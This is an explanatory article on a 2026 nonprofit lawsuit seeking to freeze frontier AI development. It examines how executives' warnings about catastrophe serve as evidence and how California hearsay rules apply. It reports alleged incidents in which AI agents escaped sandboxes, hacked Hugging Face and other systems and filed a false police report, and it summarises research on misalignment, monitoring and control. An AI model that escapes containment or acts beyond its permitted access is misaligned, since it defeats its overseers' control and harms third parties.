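# AI executives' catastrophic-risk warnings as evidence in the 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

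## The lawsuit and what it asks the court to do

*Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* is a civil lawsuit over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Four American nonprofits filed it on 12 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, a California trial court, against the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other leading AI systems. They want a judge to freeze frontier AI, a term for both the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Unusually, the suit relies on warnings from people who run these companies, who have said publicly since at least 2014 that AI could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. The plaintiffs quote those warnings as grounds for making the companies stop.

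When the plaintiffs sued, Congress had stopped short of regulating AI, and President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). In late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or penalties (*California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, EconoTimes, 2026).

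*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists four plaintiffs: Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns on online child safety; and Future Tech Insights, which does business as The Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyers are former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin of Platkin LLP, Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow LLP, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The seven defendants belong to five corporate groups: Anthropic PBC; Google LLC; Meta Platforms; OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation; and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. No executive is a defendant, so the plaintiffs must tie each person's words to a company before those words can count against it.

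### One statute, five practices

The plaintiffs sue only under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. The law bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and plaintiffs do not have to be competitors of the business they sue.

The "unlawful" part of the UCL lets a plaintiff sue a business for breaking some other law, often even where that law gives private people no right to sue. A dairy that breaks a food-safety code, for example, can face a UCL suit. But the remedies are limited. A private plaintiff can win an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something, and restitution, which is the return of money or property that the business took. Damages are unavailable, and only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties. The nonprofits ask only for an injunction.

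They call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond them;
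- deploying advanced systems whose risks are catastrophic;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can slip out of their developers' control.

Some of these practices fit the statute better than others. Section 502 of California's Penal Code already makes it a crime to knowingly break into someone else's computer, so the plaintiffs can base their hacking claim on that law, though a company would surely dispute that it "knowingly" did what its software did unprompted. No comparable statute appears to forbid developing AGI. For that practice and for recursive self-improvement, the plaintiffs need a broader rule and invoke public nuisance.

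A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the community, such as public health. Typical cases involve a polluted river or a blocked road. California's Civil Code defines nuisance broadly enough to cover anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and the plaintiffs' theory follows that wording closely. By Swenson's account, they accuse the companies of putting people's health at risk and of hindering owners from using their property, including their computers. They rely on past incidents and the potential for future harm, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

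A nuisance claim is useful to the plaintiffs because a court can find a nuisance in an activity that no legislature has prohibited. But training a model in a data centre does not by itself interfere with anyone's health or property. A hacked database is an interference in the ordinary sense, while a future catastrophe is at most a threatened interference.

The 63-page complaint also relies on the "unfair" part of the UCL, according to Pascal Hetzscholdt's Substack analysis, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). A practice can be unfair without breaking another law. California courts have not settled on one test for unfairness. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has already set. The first test would give the plaintiffs more room to argue, since they could weigh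 the scale of the feared harm directly against the benefits of more capable AI. The plaintiffs also allege that the companies' advancing models forced the nonprofits to divert resources from other planned work, which bears on their standing, or right to bring the suit.

### The order

According to EconoTimes, the lawsuit asks the court to bar each defendant from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than the best one it had on the day of the complaint. It also asks the court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research aimed at more capable ones. Hetzscholdt describes the request similarly.

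This is narrower than some headlines suggested. Swenson described a bar on new AI models, and Claims Journal described a bar on further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. By EconoTimes' account, the companies could keep selling their existing products, and could presumably release a cheaper or safer model if it was no more capable. It will often be hard to say whether a model is "more capable", because it may be better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at writing. A company that faces punishment for contempt of court needs to know in advance which of those counts.

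The first part would also freeze each company at its own level, so the company that led on 12 November would keep its lead over the other four. Developers outside the suit, in the United States or in China, could overtake all five, because an injunction binds only the parties and those who act with them. The second part alone is less drastic because it would leave human researchers free to continue. A judge unwilling to cap capability could still forbid AI-run research.

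State governments have asked for less than the nonprofits. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to keep it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that California's attorney general sued within days of the nonprofits. The orders that Florida and the eight states seek would let OpenAI resume development if it met their conditions, while the nonprofits' order, as reported, contains no such condition.

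After Florida's September filing, OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards in place. Defendants often cite voluntary steps like this to argue that a court order is unnecessary. The plaintiffs can answer that, without an order, OpenAI could resume training whenever it chose.

### Why the complaint pairs incidents with warnings

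The complaint opens with loss-of-control incidents, events in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that in July hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The platform was Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI, and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hetzscholdt notes that OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and Hugging Face has published its own findings. Reports followed that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar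 events. The plaintiffs single out four: an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. The news stories they cite attribute the first two to OpenAI's systems and the others to Anthropic's. The opening paragraph mentions no incident at Google, Meta or SpaceX.

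These events are the plaintiffs' present harm, but none of them comes near a catastrophe. A judge who looked only at a false police tip and a bypassed paywall might order tighter containment or better monitoring, but would have little reason to halt a whole line of research. The plaintiffs therefore write in the second paragraph that "this is just the beginning," and then quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, SpaceX's Elon Musk and others on how badly AI could turn out. Without the incidents, though, those quotations would only be forecasts.

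The plaintiffs argue that AI systems will only become more capable, that the companies do not understand how the systems work inside, and that no reliable method exists for controlling them. If all of that is right, small failures now are early instances of large failures later. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but thinks this inference is too hasty, because not fully understanding a system is different from being unable to control it, and people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with complete certainty. The comparison helps the companies less than it seems to, because regulators test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them, and Congress has set up nothing of the kind for frontier AI.

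California's attorney general offers a different explanation of the July attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" and blaming OpenAI for testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If one laboratory's carelessness caused the attack, an order to run that laboratory properly might be enough. To justify a freeze across five corporate groups, the nonprofits need to show that the cause was the technology itself or the race to build it.

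### What counts as proof at each stage

A complaint needs only allegations, so the plaintiffs can use a quotation from a magazine and an incident reported in a newspaper without anyone confirming either under oath. Each defendant has thirty days to respond after the plaintiffs serve (formally deliver) the complaint.

Defendants who think a case has no legal basis usually file a demurrer, an objection that the complaint fails even if its factual allegations are true. The judge hears no witnesses at this stage, and the plaintiffs would not yet have to prove that the executives said the words attributed to them. But the judge need not accept legal conclusions or speculation. The judge would assume that Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, but might not assume that he is right, even though the plaintiffs allege that too ("Unfortunately, Defendants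 are not wrong"). If the demurrer succeeds, judges commonly let plaintiffs amend the complaint. The companies might also file an anti-SLAPP motion, a California motion to strike claims that arise from protected speech or petitioning. If the judge agreed that the claims arise from such activity, the plaintiffs would have to produce evidence much earlier than usual.

A preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending, and the plaintiffs have to ask for it in a separate motion. Allegations are no longer enough at this stage. The judge decides largely from sworn declarations and exhibits, after considering how likely the plaintiffs are to win and what each side could lose in the meantime. Newspaper stories can now be challenged as hearsay, meaning statements made outside the hearing and offered to prove that they are true. As evidence of the July attack, the plaintiffs would want OpenAI's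 own account or a declaration from an engineer at Hugging Face.

Cost is another obstacle to a preliminary injunction. California law requires a private party that wins one to post an undertaking, a financial guarantee against the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. State governments are exempt. The undertaking for a freeze on five of the world's leading AI developers could far exceed a nonprofit's means unless the judge set it low. The process can also be slow. Florida's September motion was still pending in mid-November.

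If the case survives the demurrer, the plaintiffs can use discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony, to question executives under oath about what they meant and to obtain internal risk assessments. Either side can then ask for summary judgment by arguing that no real dispute of fact remains to be tried. A judge decides a UCL trial without a jury. To win the permanent order they seek, the plaintiffs would have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, with admissible evidence and witnesses whom the companies' lawyers can cross-examine.

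The case had hardly moved by early December 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers published the complaint with the case number left blank. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November, and later news coverage appears not to name a judge or report a response. The lack of a response means little so far, because even a defendant served on the day of filing would have had until 12 December to respond. Meta declined to comment on the suit to Reuters.

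Defendants have the same thirty days to remove the case, which means moving it from state to federal court, and there is no sign yet that any company has tried. Removal would not be easy. The plaintiffs sue under state law alone, so it is hard to argue that the case belongs in federal court because of its subject. The other common ground for removal, that the parties are citizens of different states, is unavailable once the plaintiffs have served a defendant that is being sued in its home state, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

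## The warnings the complaint quotes

The plaintiffs quote ten warnings in paragraphs 7 to 11 of the complaint, the oldest from October 2014 and the newest from the week they sued. Most of the quotations are accurate word for word, but the plaintiffs often leave out qualifications next to the quoted words. The most frightening lines tend to be the oldest, from years when the speaker did not run an AI company.

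| Quoted words | Speaker and post at the time | Occasion | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to "the end of the world" | Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator | Conference interview, June 2015 | Casual remark |
| "greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator | Personal blog, February 2015 | Considered essay |
| "prep[s] for survival" | Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator and co-chair of OpenAI | *New Yorker* profile, October 2016 | Casual remark |
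| "really, really badly" | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Conference interview, September 2025 | Casual remark |
| Large-scale biological attack | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Senate hearing, July 2023 | Testimony |
| "catastrophic AI-related incident" | Anthropic | Amended Form S-1, 10 November 2026 | Securities filing |
| "summoning the demon" | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | University symposium, October 2014 | Casual remark |
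| "civilization destruction" | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | Television interview, April 2023 | Casual remark |
| "permanently destroy humanity" | Researchers at Google DeepMind | Technical paper, April 2025 | Research paper |
| Keeping "control over superintelligence" | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Company website, August 2026 | Considered essay |

Half of the ten warnings are unscripted remarks, including the only two estimates of how likely catastrophe is: Altman's "probably most likely" and Amodei's 25 per cent. The plaintiffs cite news stories or other second-hand accounts for six of the ten. This is enough for a complaint, but the originals sometimes read differently.

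### OpenAI

Altman made the most quoted remark while he was running Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. Mike Curtis, Airbnb's head of engineering, was interviewing him on stage at an Airbnb conference when Altman said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," adding that there would be great companies in the meantime. Altman, Musk and others did not found OpenAI until that December. The plaintiffs do call Altman OpenAI's "now-CEO", but they also write that he "announced" the end of the world, which makes an onstage remark sound like an official statement.

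Journalists took Altman's remark more lightly. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* listed it among his "most choice thoughts" from an interview that also covered a technology bubble and whether it is better to live near a coal plant or a nuclear plant. In *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, Shin (2023) wrote that the remark was "at least partially in jest", but added that Altman often expresses real worry.

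The wording of Altman's line also varies. The plaintiffs took their version from a 2024 article by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* has a fuller version, in which Altman begins with "I think" and says that AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world. Those words make the line sound more like a joke. The plaintiffs did not necessarily cut them, since Business Insider's report on the interview lacks them too.

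Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* objects that the quotation usually circulates without its context. Some of that context helps the plaintiffs. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that Altman said in the same interview that he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Someone who would consider spending that much on a danger takes it seriously, even if he jokes about it, and presumably thinks the money could help.

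Altman's blog post from four months earlier is better evidence of what he believed. In it he wrote that the development of superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." The plaintiffs' ellipsis removes only an abbreviation, but they also leave out the sentence's first two words, "Development of", which name the activity they want to stop.

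Altman's next sentence is less helpful to the plaintiffs, because he wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human being. He was ranking AI first for how much it could destroy, so the post is weak evidence that he thought destruction was likely.

In a second part of the post, on what to do about the danger, Altman called for government regulation and suggested, among other safeguards, that self-improving software should need human intervention before each new round of improvement. The nonprofits ask the court for something similar, to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own, so this passage would be more useful to them than the quotation about the end of the world. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, which reposts both parts, describes them as among the clearest explanations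 of the danger by anyone at a company building AGI, while noting that they predate OpenAI. Altman also thanked Dario Amodei for reading drafts, so the two men, who gave half of the ten warnings, did not form their views independently.

The plaintiffs altered the *New Yorker* quotation more than any other. They write that Altman "prep[s] for survival" because of the risk of "A.I. . . . attack[ing] us". In Tad Friend's profile, Altman was telling startup founders about his hobbies. He said that when his friends get drunk, they talk about how the world will end, and he gave three of their scenarios: a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI, and nations fighting over scarce resources with nuclear weapons. His supplies included antibiotics, gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radiation. The plaintiffs made one of his three reasons look like the only one. However, this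 is the only quotation of Altman's from after he took a post at OpenAI, where he was then co-chair.

### Anthropic

Amodei has led Anthropic since co-founding it in 2021, so the company cannot object that his warning predates it. At an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", a half-joking term for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. He put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. The plaintiffs quote only that part of his forecast. Swenson also gives the rest, a 75 per cent chance that AI's future goes well.

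Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That phrase does not have to mean extinction. Readers of the complaint could work out the other 75 per cent, but they could not tell that he expected a good future in that case, rather than a mediocre one or a long run of smaller disasters. His optimism helps to explain why he keeps building AI despite the risk he sees.

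The plaintiffs then write that "this threat, according to Amodei, includes the potential for a large-scale biological attack." They have joined two statements made more than two years apart. Amodei gave the warning about biological attack in July 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. He had not yet given the 25 per cent figure, so he was not explaining it.

On its own, Amodei's Senate testimony is more specific than his other statements in the complaint. He told the senators that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said the models of the time could supply some of the steps that are hard to find in textbooks or online, but only incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued in a straight line and nobody put appropriate safeguards in place, he saw a substantial risk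 that within two or three years AI would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He asked Congress to require testing of new models. The plaintiffs, who cite a Reuters report of the hearing, mention neither the condition about safeguards nor the time frame, though the time frame would have helped their case because the two or three years had passed by the time they sued.

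The newest warning, and the only one a defendant issued in its own name, comes from Anthropic's amended Form S-1, the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed the amended form on 10 November 2026, two days before the suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote the phrase "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident," then add in their own words that this harm is so great that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite it.

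Anthropic was telling investors how large a loss could be and that it might have to bear losses no insurer would cover. The quoted words don't indicate how probable such an incident is. Securities law also gives companies strong reasons to disclose risks in such filings, which limits how far the statement can be read as a confession. Even so, nobody can dismiss it as a joke or a slip of the tongue, because lawyers and executives review a registration statement line by line.

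### SpaceX

Musk's two quotations are accurate, but SpaceX was not developing frontier AI when he made either statement. It did not acquire xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, until February 2026.

Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in October 2014, while answering an audience question at a symposium held by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department. The plaintiffs cite a CBS News report. Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He then compared its developers to the man in a story who draws a pentagram, brings holy water and feels sure that he can control the demon, and added that it does not work out. The comparison is about people overestimating their ability to control something, which is very close to what the plaintiffs allege, yet they quote only the three words that sound like superstition. In the same answer, Musk said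 he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level.

"Civilization destruction" comes from Musk's interview with Tucker Carlson, which Fox News broadcast in April 2023. The plaintiffs leave out a qualification from the middle of the sentence. Musk said that AI had this potential "however small one may regard that probability", and then insisted that the probability was not trivial. So he was describing a risk that he thought worth acting on even if it was small, which does not fit well with the plaintiffs' claim in paragraph 2 that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to catastrophe.

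In the same interview, Musk announced that he would build his own truth-seeking AI, which he argued would be unlikely to wipe out people because it would find them interesting. The CNN report that the plaintiffs cite noted in its headline that Musk was giving the warning even as he invested in the technology. For the plaintiffs, the announcement is the more damaging part of the interview because it shows Musk entering the business with the danger in mind.

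### Google

The plaintiffs quote no Google executive. They rely instead on *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. They cite it through a *Fortune* article whose headline says the paper predicts that AGI "will match human skills by 2030". The plaintiffs write more cautiously that AGI "could plausibly" arrive by then. This is close to the original, in which Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about timing but find 2030 plausible.

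The plaintiffs then say that AGI could cause severe harms, including harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Shah and colleagues use those words to explain what they mean by "severe harm". They give risks that would permanently destroy humanity as a clear example, and leave society to decide which less extreme harms count as severe. The plaintiffs' sentence is a fair reading of this, but the researchers are defining the subject of their paper and do not estimate how likely the destruction of humanity is.

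Most of the paper is about prevention. Shah and colleagues divide the risks into misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions), honest mistakes, and harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They propose to counter misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities early and restricting access to them, and to counter misalignment by training the model to behave as intended, then monitoring and restricting it in case the training has failed. Google can cite this as evidence that it takes care. The plaintiffs can point out that many of these techniques are still research problems, and that Google has gone on building more capable models in the meantime.

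The plaintiffs do not quote what the paper says about self-improvement in paragraph 10. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, which could set off a period of accelerating progress. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and effort invested, which would give developers some chance to test their safeguards as they go. The plaintiffs' "runaway process" matches the possible acceleration but leaves out this assumption.

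### Meta

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is the least alarmed of the leaders in the complaint, and the plaintiffs had to trim his sentence to make it fit their case. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he listed "many important concerns we are focused on addressing". The plaintiffs drop the last five words, so concerns Meta says it is working on read like concessions. They also drop the start of the list, which covers job losses and whether local communities benefit from data centres. An ellipsis then removes government tyranny and American leadership, leaving cyberattacks, biological risk and control over superintelligence.

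One of the complaint's ellipses weakens the plaintiffs' case by removing the word "ultimately". Zuckerberg used the word to introduce his point about control, which gave that point more importance than the rest of the list.

The essay as a whole argues against alarm. Zuckerberg finds it "surprising" that so much of what AI developers say is "so filled with doom", and does not understand why anyone who expects AI to make most people irrelevant would rush to build it. The plaintiffs make much the same complaint about the whole industry, but Zuckerberg directs it at his competitors. He concludes that everyone should have superintelligence, because many systems with different owners would keep one another in check. He warns against any policy that delays American models, even by a month. Platformer objects that his argument turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the first problem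 is whether anyone can control the systems.

The plaintiffs could have quoted stronger material from later in the essay. Zuckerberg describes the concern that AI might gain enough power that it "at worst puts humanity in peril". He also sets out a dilemma about recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not give its system a substantial share of computing power to do so will fall behind. But a self-improving system might learn to use computing power so efficiently that, with only a fraction of the world's supply, it would outweigh everyone else combined. Zuckerberg sees no clear way to rely on such a system being benevolent.

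He nevertheless proposes that Meta and like-minded companies devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive, as long as the significant majority of their computing power serves goals that people have chosen. He writes that the laboratories should coordinate and adjust if an AI system shows signs of harmful behaviour. Recursive self-improvement is one of the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. His discussion of it helps the plaintiffs more than the sentence they quoted, because a defendant's chief executive is explaining both why the practice is dangerous and why his company intends to do it.

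### From warnings to knowledge

The plaintiffs state what the quotations are meant to show before presenting them. In paragraph 2 they write that "Defendants tell us" the technology poses catastrophic risks, that the companies put very high odds on extreme devastation, including the death of every human being, and that the companies expect AI to start improving itself soon. In paragraph 3 they add that science and independent experts agree. In paragraphs 5 and 6 they go further and allege that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended and that there is no reliable method to control them.

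The claim about catastrophic risk has good support. Amodei's testimony, Anthropic's filing, the DeepMind paper and Zuckerberg's essay are all serious statements that describe some form of catastrophe as a real possibility.

The claim about odds is much weaker. Among the people quoted, only Amodei gives a number, and he did not say it was the chance that everyone dies. Altman's "probably most likely" is stronger, if he meant it. Neither the DeepMind paper nor Zuckerberg's essay contains any odds. By writing "Defendants" throughout, the plaintiffs attribute to all five groups a forecast that one group's chief executive made onstage.

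None of the ten quotations mentions self-improvement, although the plaintiffs could have found it in Zuckerberg's essay and the DeepMind paper. None of them addresses the allegation that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems, either. Musk's 2014 demon metaphor comes closest, but it cannot show what SpaceX knows about its current models.

Hetzscholdt reports that the plaintiffs also cite acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that much of what happens inside their models remains poorly understood. He mentions none by Meta or SpaceX. These admissions are less dramatic than talk of extinction, but they concern existing products and come from people in a position to know. The loss-of-control incidents may be even better evidence, because a company that has investigated break-ins by its own agents can hardly deny knowing that its systems sometimes act against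 its wishes.

Some people who have worked at these companies have been blunter than their chief executives. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, warning that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege nearly the same thing in paragraph 2. But this is one person's account of what colleagues believe, and a former employee does not speak for Anthropic.

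Elsewhere in the complaint, the plaintiffs use the warnings to argue about who should decide whether AI development continues. In a passage that Reuters quoted, they write that no other industry may treat the development of products "that could kill us all" as inevitable, and that none has a right to regulate itself. This argument depends less on whether Amodei's 25 per cent figure is correct. The plaintiffs can say that if the companies sincerely believe anything like it, they should not be the only ones to decide whether to go on.

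### Statements since the filing

The chief executives had become more explicit in the months before the suit. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk called for "pacing" AI development, as Yank-Jacobs noted in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (2026). Zuckerberg did not join them, and said on 15 September that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety on its own, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). His reliance on liability makes it harder for Meta to object to being sued over safety.

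Ten days after the filing, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, provided a better quotation than the one in the complaint. He wrote on X on 22 November that superintelligence was coming soon, and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He posted this after Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, announced that he had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Unlike Altman and Musk in the 2010s, Wang was describing technology that his own employer was trying to build.

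The context limits how the plaintiffs can use Wang's statement. The word "unconstrained" leaves room for a constrained version, and Wang went on to argue that a "handover" of society to AI was avoidable. He criticised people in the industry for "lazy thinking" when they call superintelligence inevitable, a criticism the plaintiffs also make. In a later post he defended Meta's record, citing "rigorous processes" to make every step safe and Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people. On the same day, Musk promoted SpaceX's plans and promised to use "a lot of" superintelligence in future.

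On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each went beyond warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The plaintiffs can cite this as proof that a frontier developer can stop for a while, though Anthropic will say that it did so without a court order.

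Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The nonprofits also want a cap on capability, but they are asking a court to hold the companies to the level of 12 November 2026. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, the companies would agree on the cap themselves and raise it as their safeguards improved.

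## When an executive's words count as the company's

California courts exclude hearsay unless a statute makes an exception, and almost every warning in the complaint is hearsay if the plaintiffs use it to prove that AI is dangerous. Section 1200 of the state's Evidence Code defines hearsay as any statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that it is true, however well informed the speaker was. Amodei gave his 25 per cent figure on a conference stage, where he was not under oath and no opposing lawyer could ask how he had arrived at it.

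Three exceptions cover statements from the other side of a lawsuit. Section 1220 admits a party's own words, section 1221 admits words the party has adopted, and section 1222 admits the words of someone the party authorized to speak. The nonprofits sued companies, not executives, so they will depend mostly on section 1222.

### A party's own words

If a driver tells a bystander that she ran a red light, the person she hit can use those words against her under section 1220. A California Law Revision Commission memo cites the law professor Jack Friedenthal for the usual reason, which is that the party will be at the trial and can correct or explain what she said. In *People v. Ruiz* (2016), which the legal research service Alexi excerpts, the court noted that section 1220 covers all of a party's statements, whether or not anyone would call them admissions.

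The rule also covers what a party said in a private capacity. If Altman were a defendant, the plaintiffs could use his February 2015 blog post against him, even though he wrote it before OpenAI existed. Florida has sued both Altman and OpenAI, and can try to use the post against him under its own evidence law. The nonprofits would first have to add him to their case, and even then they could use his early statements only against him, not against OpenAI.

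Section 1224 is unlikely to help the nonprofits get around this. It applies when one party's liability depends on someone else's, as a guarantor's depends on a borrower's. The borrower's words are then as admissible against the guarantor as they would be against the borrower, according to Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1224*. But the nonprofits allege that the companies themselves are breaking the law, and that claim doesn't depend on Altman or Musk being personally liable.

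### Who can speak for a company

A corporation can make statements only through its officers and agents, as the California Court of Appeal's *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* (2022) explains, so courts usually treat those statements as authorized admissions under section 1222. The legislature has not changed that section since 1965, according to Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1222*. The speaker must have had the company's authority to make statements on the subject, and whoever offers the statement must produce enough evidence of that authority. The judge may admit the statement first and hear that evidence afterwards.

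Few companies write down who may speak about what, so courts often have to infer it. The test comes from Sills (1997), in *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America, Inc.*, an age discrimination case. George O'Mary lost his job there in 1990. Another manager, Robert Jones, testified in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) about a meeting that Herb Craft, a vice-president, had called with his managers. Jones said Craft told them that the founder of Mitsubishi's American companies wanted to replace managers over 40 with younger ones, and that the president agreed. Jones died before the trial. The trial judge kept his account from the jury as "hearsay of the worst order", and Mitsubishi won. The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to admit the evidence.

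Nobody disputed that the founder and the president could speak for the company, but the parties disagreed about Craft, a vice-president. Sills declined to hold that a vice-president can make admissions for the company because of the title alone. A court has to look at the employee's usual authority, how the statement relates to that authority, and what the statement is relevant to. Craft's statement counted because vice-presidents ordinarily relay company policy to their subordinates. It also helped that he spoke in a company conference room on company time. If he had instead told them why O'Mary in particular was laid off, the statement would not have counted, because Craft had no part in that decision.

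The older cases that Sills reviewed depend on the same connection between the job and the statement. A superintendent who prepared prunes for sale could not admit on the grower's behalf that the prunes were unfit to sell, because selling them was not his job. A hospital doctor who had not been in the operating room could not admit that a patient had received too much anaesthetic. But the manager in charge of a bathhouse could admit that its shower floor was slippery.

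In *Bowser*, the buyers of a truck with a defective engine used 19 internal documents to show what Ford knew about the engine. The California Court of Appeal found that 14 of them were authorized admissions. A job title is enough on its own only for people near the top of an organization. For everyone else, the party offering the statement has to show what the person's duties were. The director of Ford's North American diesel programme qualified easily because his job was to fix this engine. A purchasing manager who wrote that the engine's launch was "not going well" did not qualify, because the buyers had proved only his title.

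The buyers could not fill such gaps from the documents themselves. An email signature that gives the sender's title is also hearsay, so it does not prove that the sender held the post. Proving the title is a formality for a chief executive, but it could become an obstacle if the nonprofits obtain thousands of messages from engineers whose duties nobody outside the company knows. The court published this part of its opinion, so it binds San Francisco's trial judges unless another appellate court disagrees.

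### The ten quotations

The speakers must also have had authority when they spoke, and three of the complaint's ten quotations fail this requirement. In the California Supreme Court's *Dart Industries, Inc. v. Commercial Union Ins. Co.* (2002), a drug company wanted to use a letter from an insurance broker to prove the terms of a policy that both sides had lost. The court allowed it because the brokerage was still the insurer's agent when the broker wrote the letter in 1970.

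| Quotation | Did the defendant exist? | Did the speaker hold office there? | Authorized to speak on AI? | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "end of the world" (Altman, June 2015) | No | No | No | Onstage interview, probably recorded |
| "greatest threat" (Altman, February 2015) | No | No | No | Blog post |
| "prep[s] for survival" (Altman, 2016) | Only the nonprofit | Yes, co-chair | Doubtful on this occasion | Reporter's notes or tape, if kept |
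| "really, really badly" (Amodei, 2025) | Yes | Yes, chief executive | Yes | Onstage interview, probably recorded |
| Biological attack (Amodei, 2023) | Yes | Yes, chief executive | Yes | Official hearing record |
| "catastrophic AI-related incident" (Anthropic, 2026) | Yes | The company's own document | Yes | Securities filing |
| "summoning the demon" (Musk, 2014) | No | No | No | University recording |
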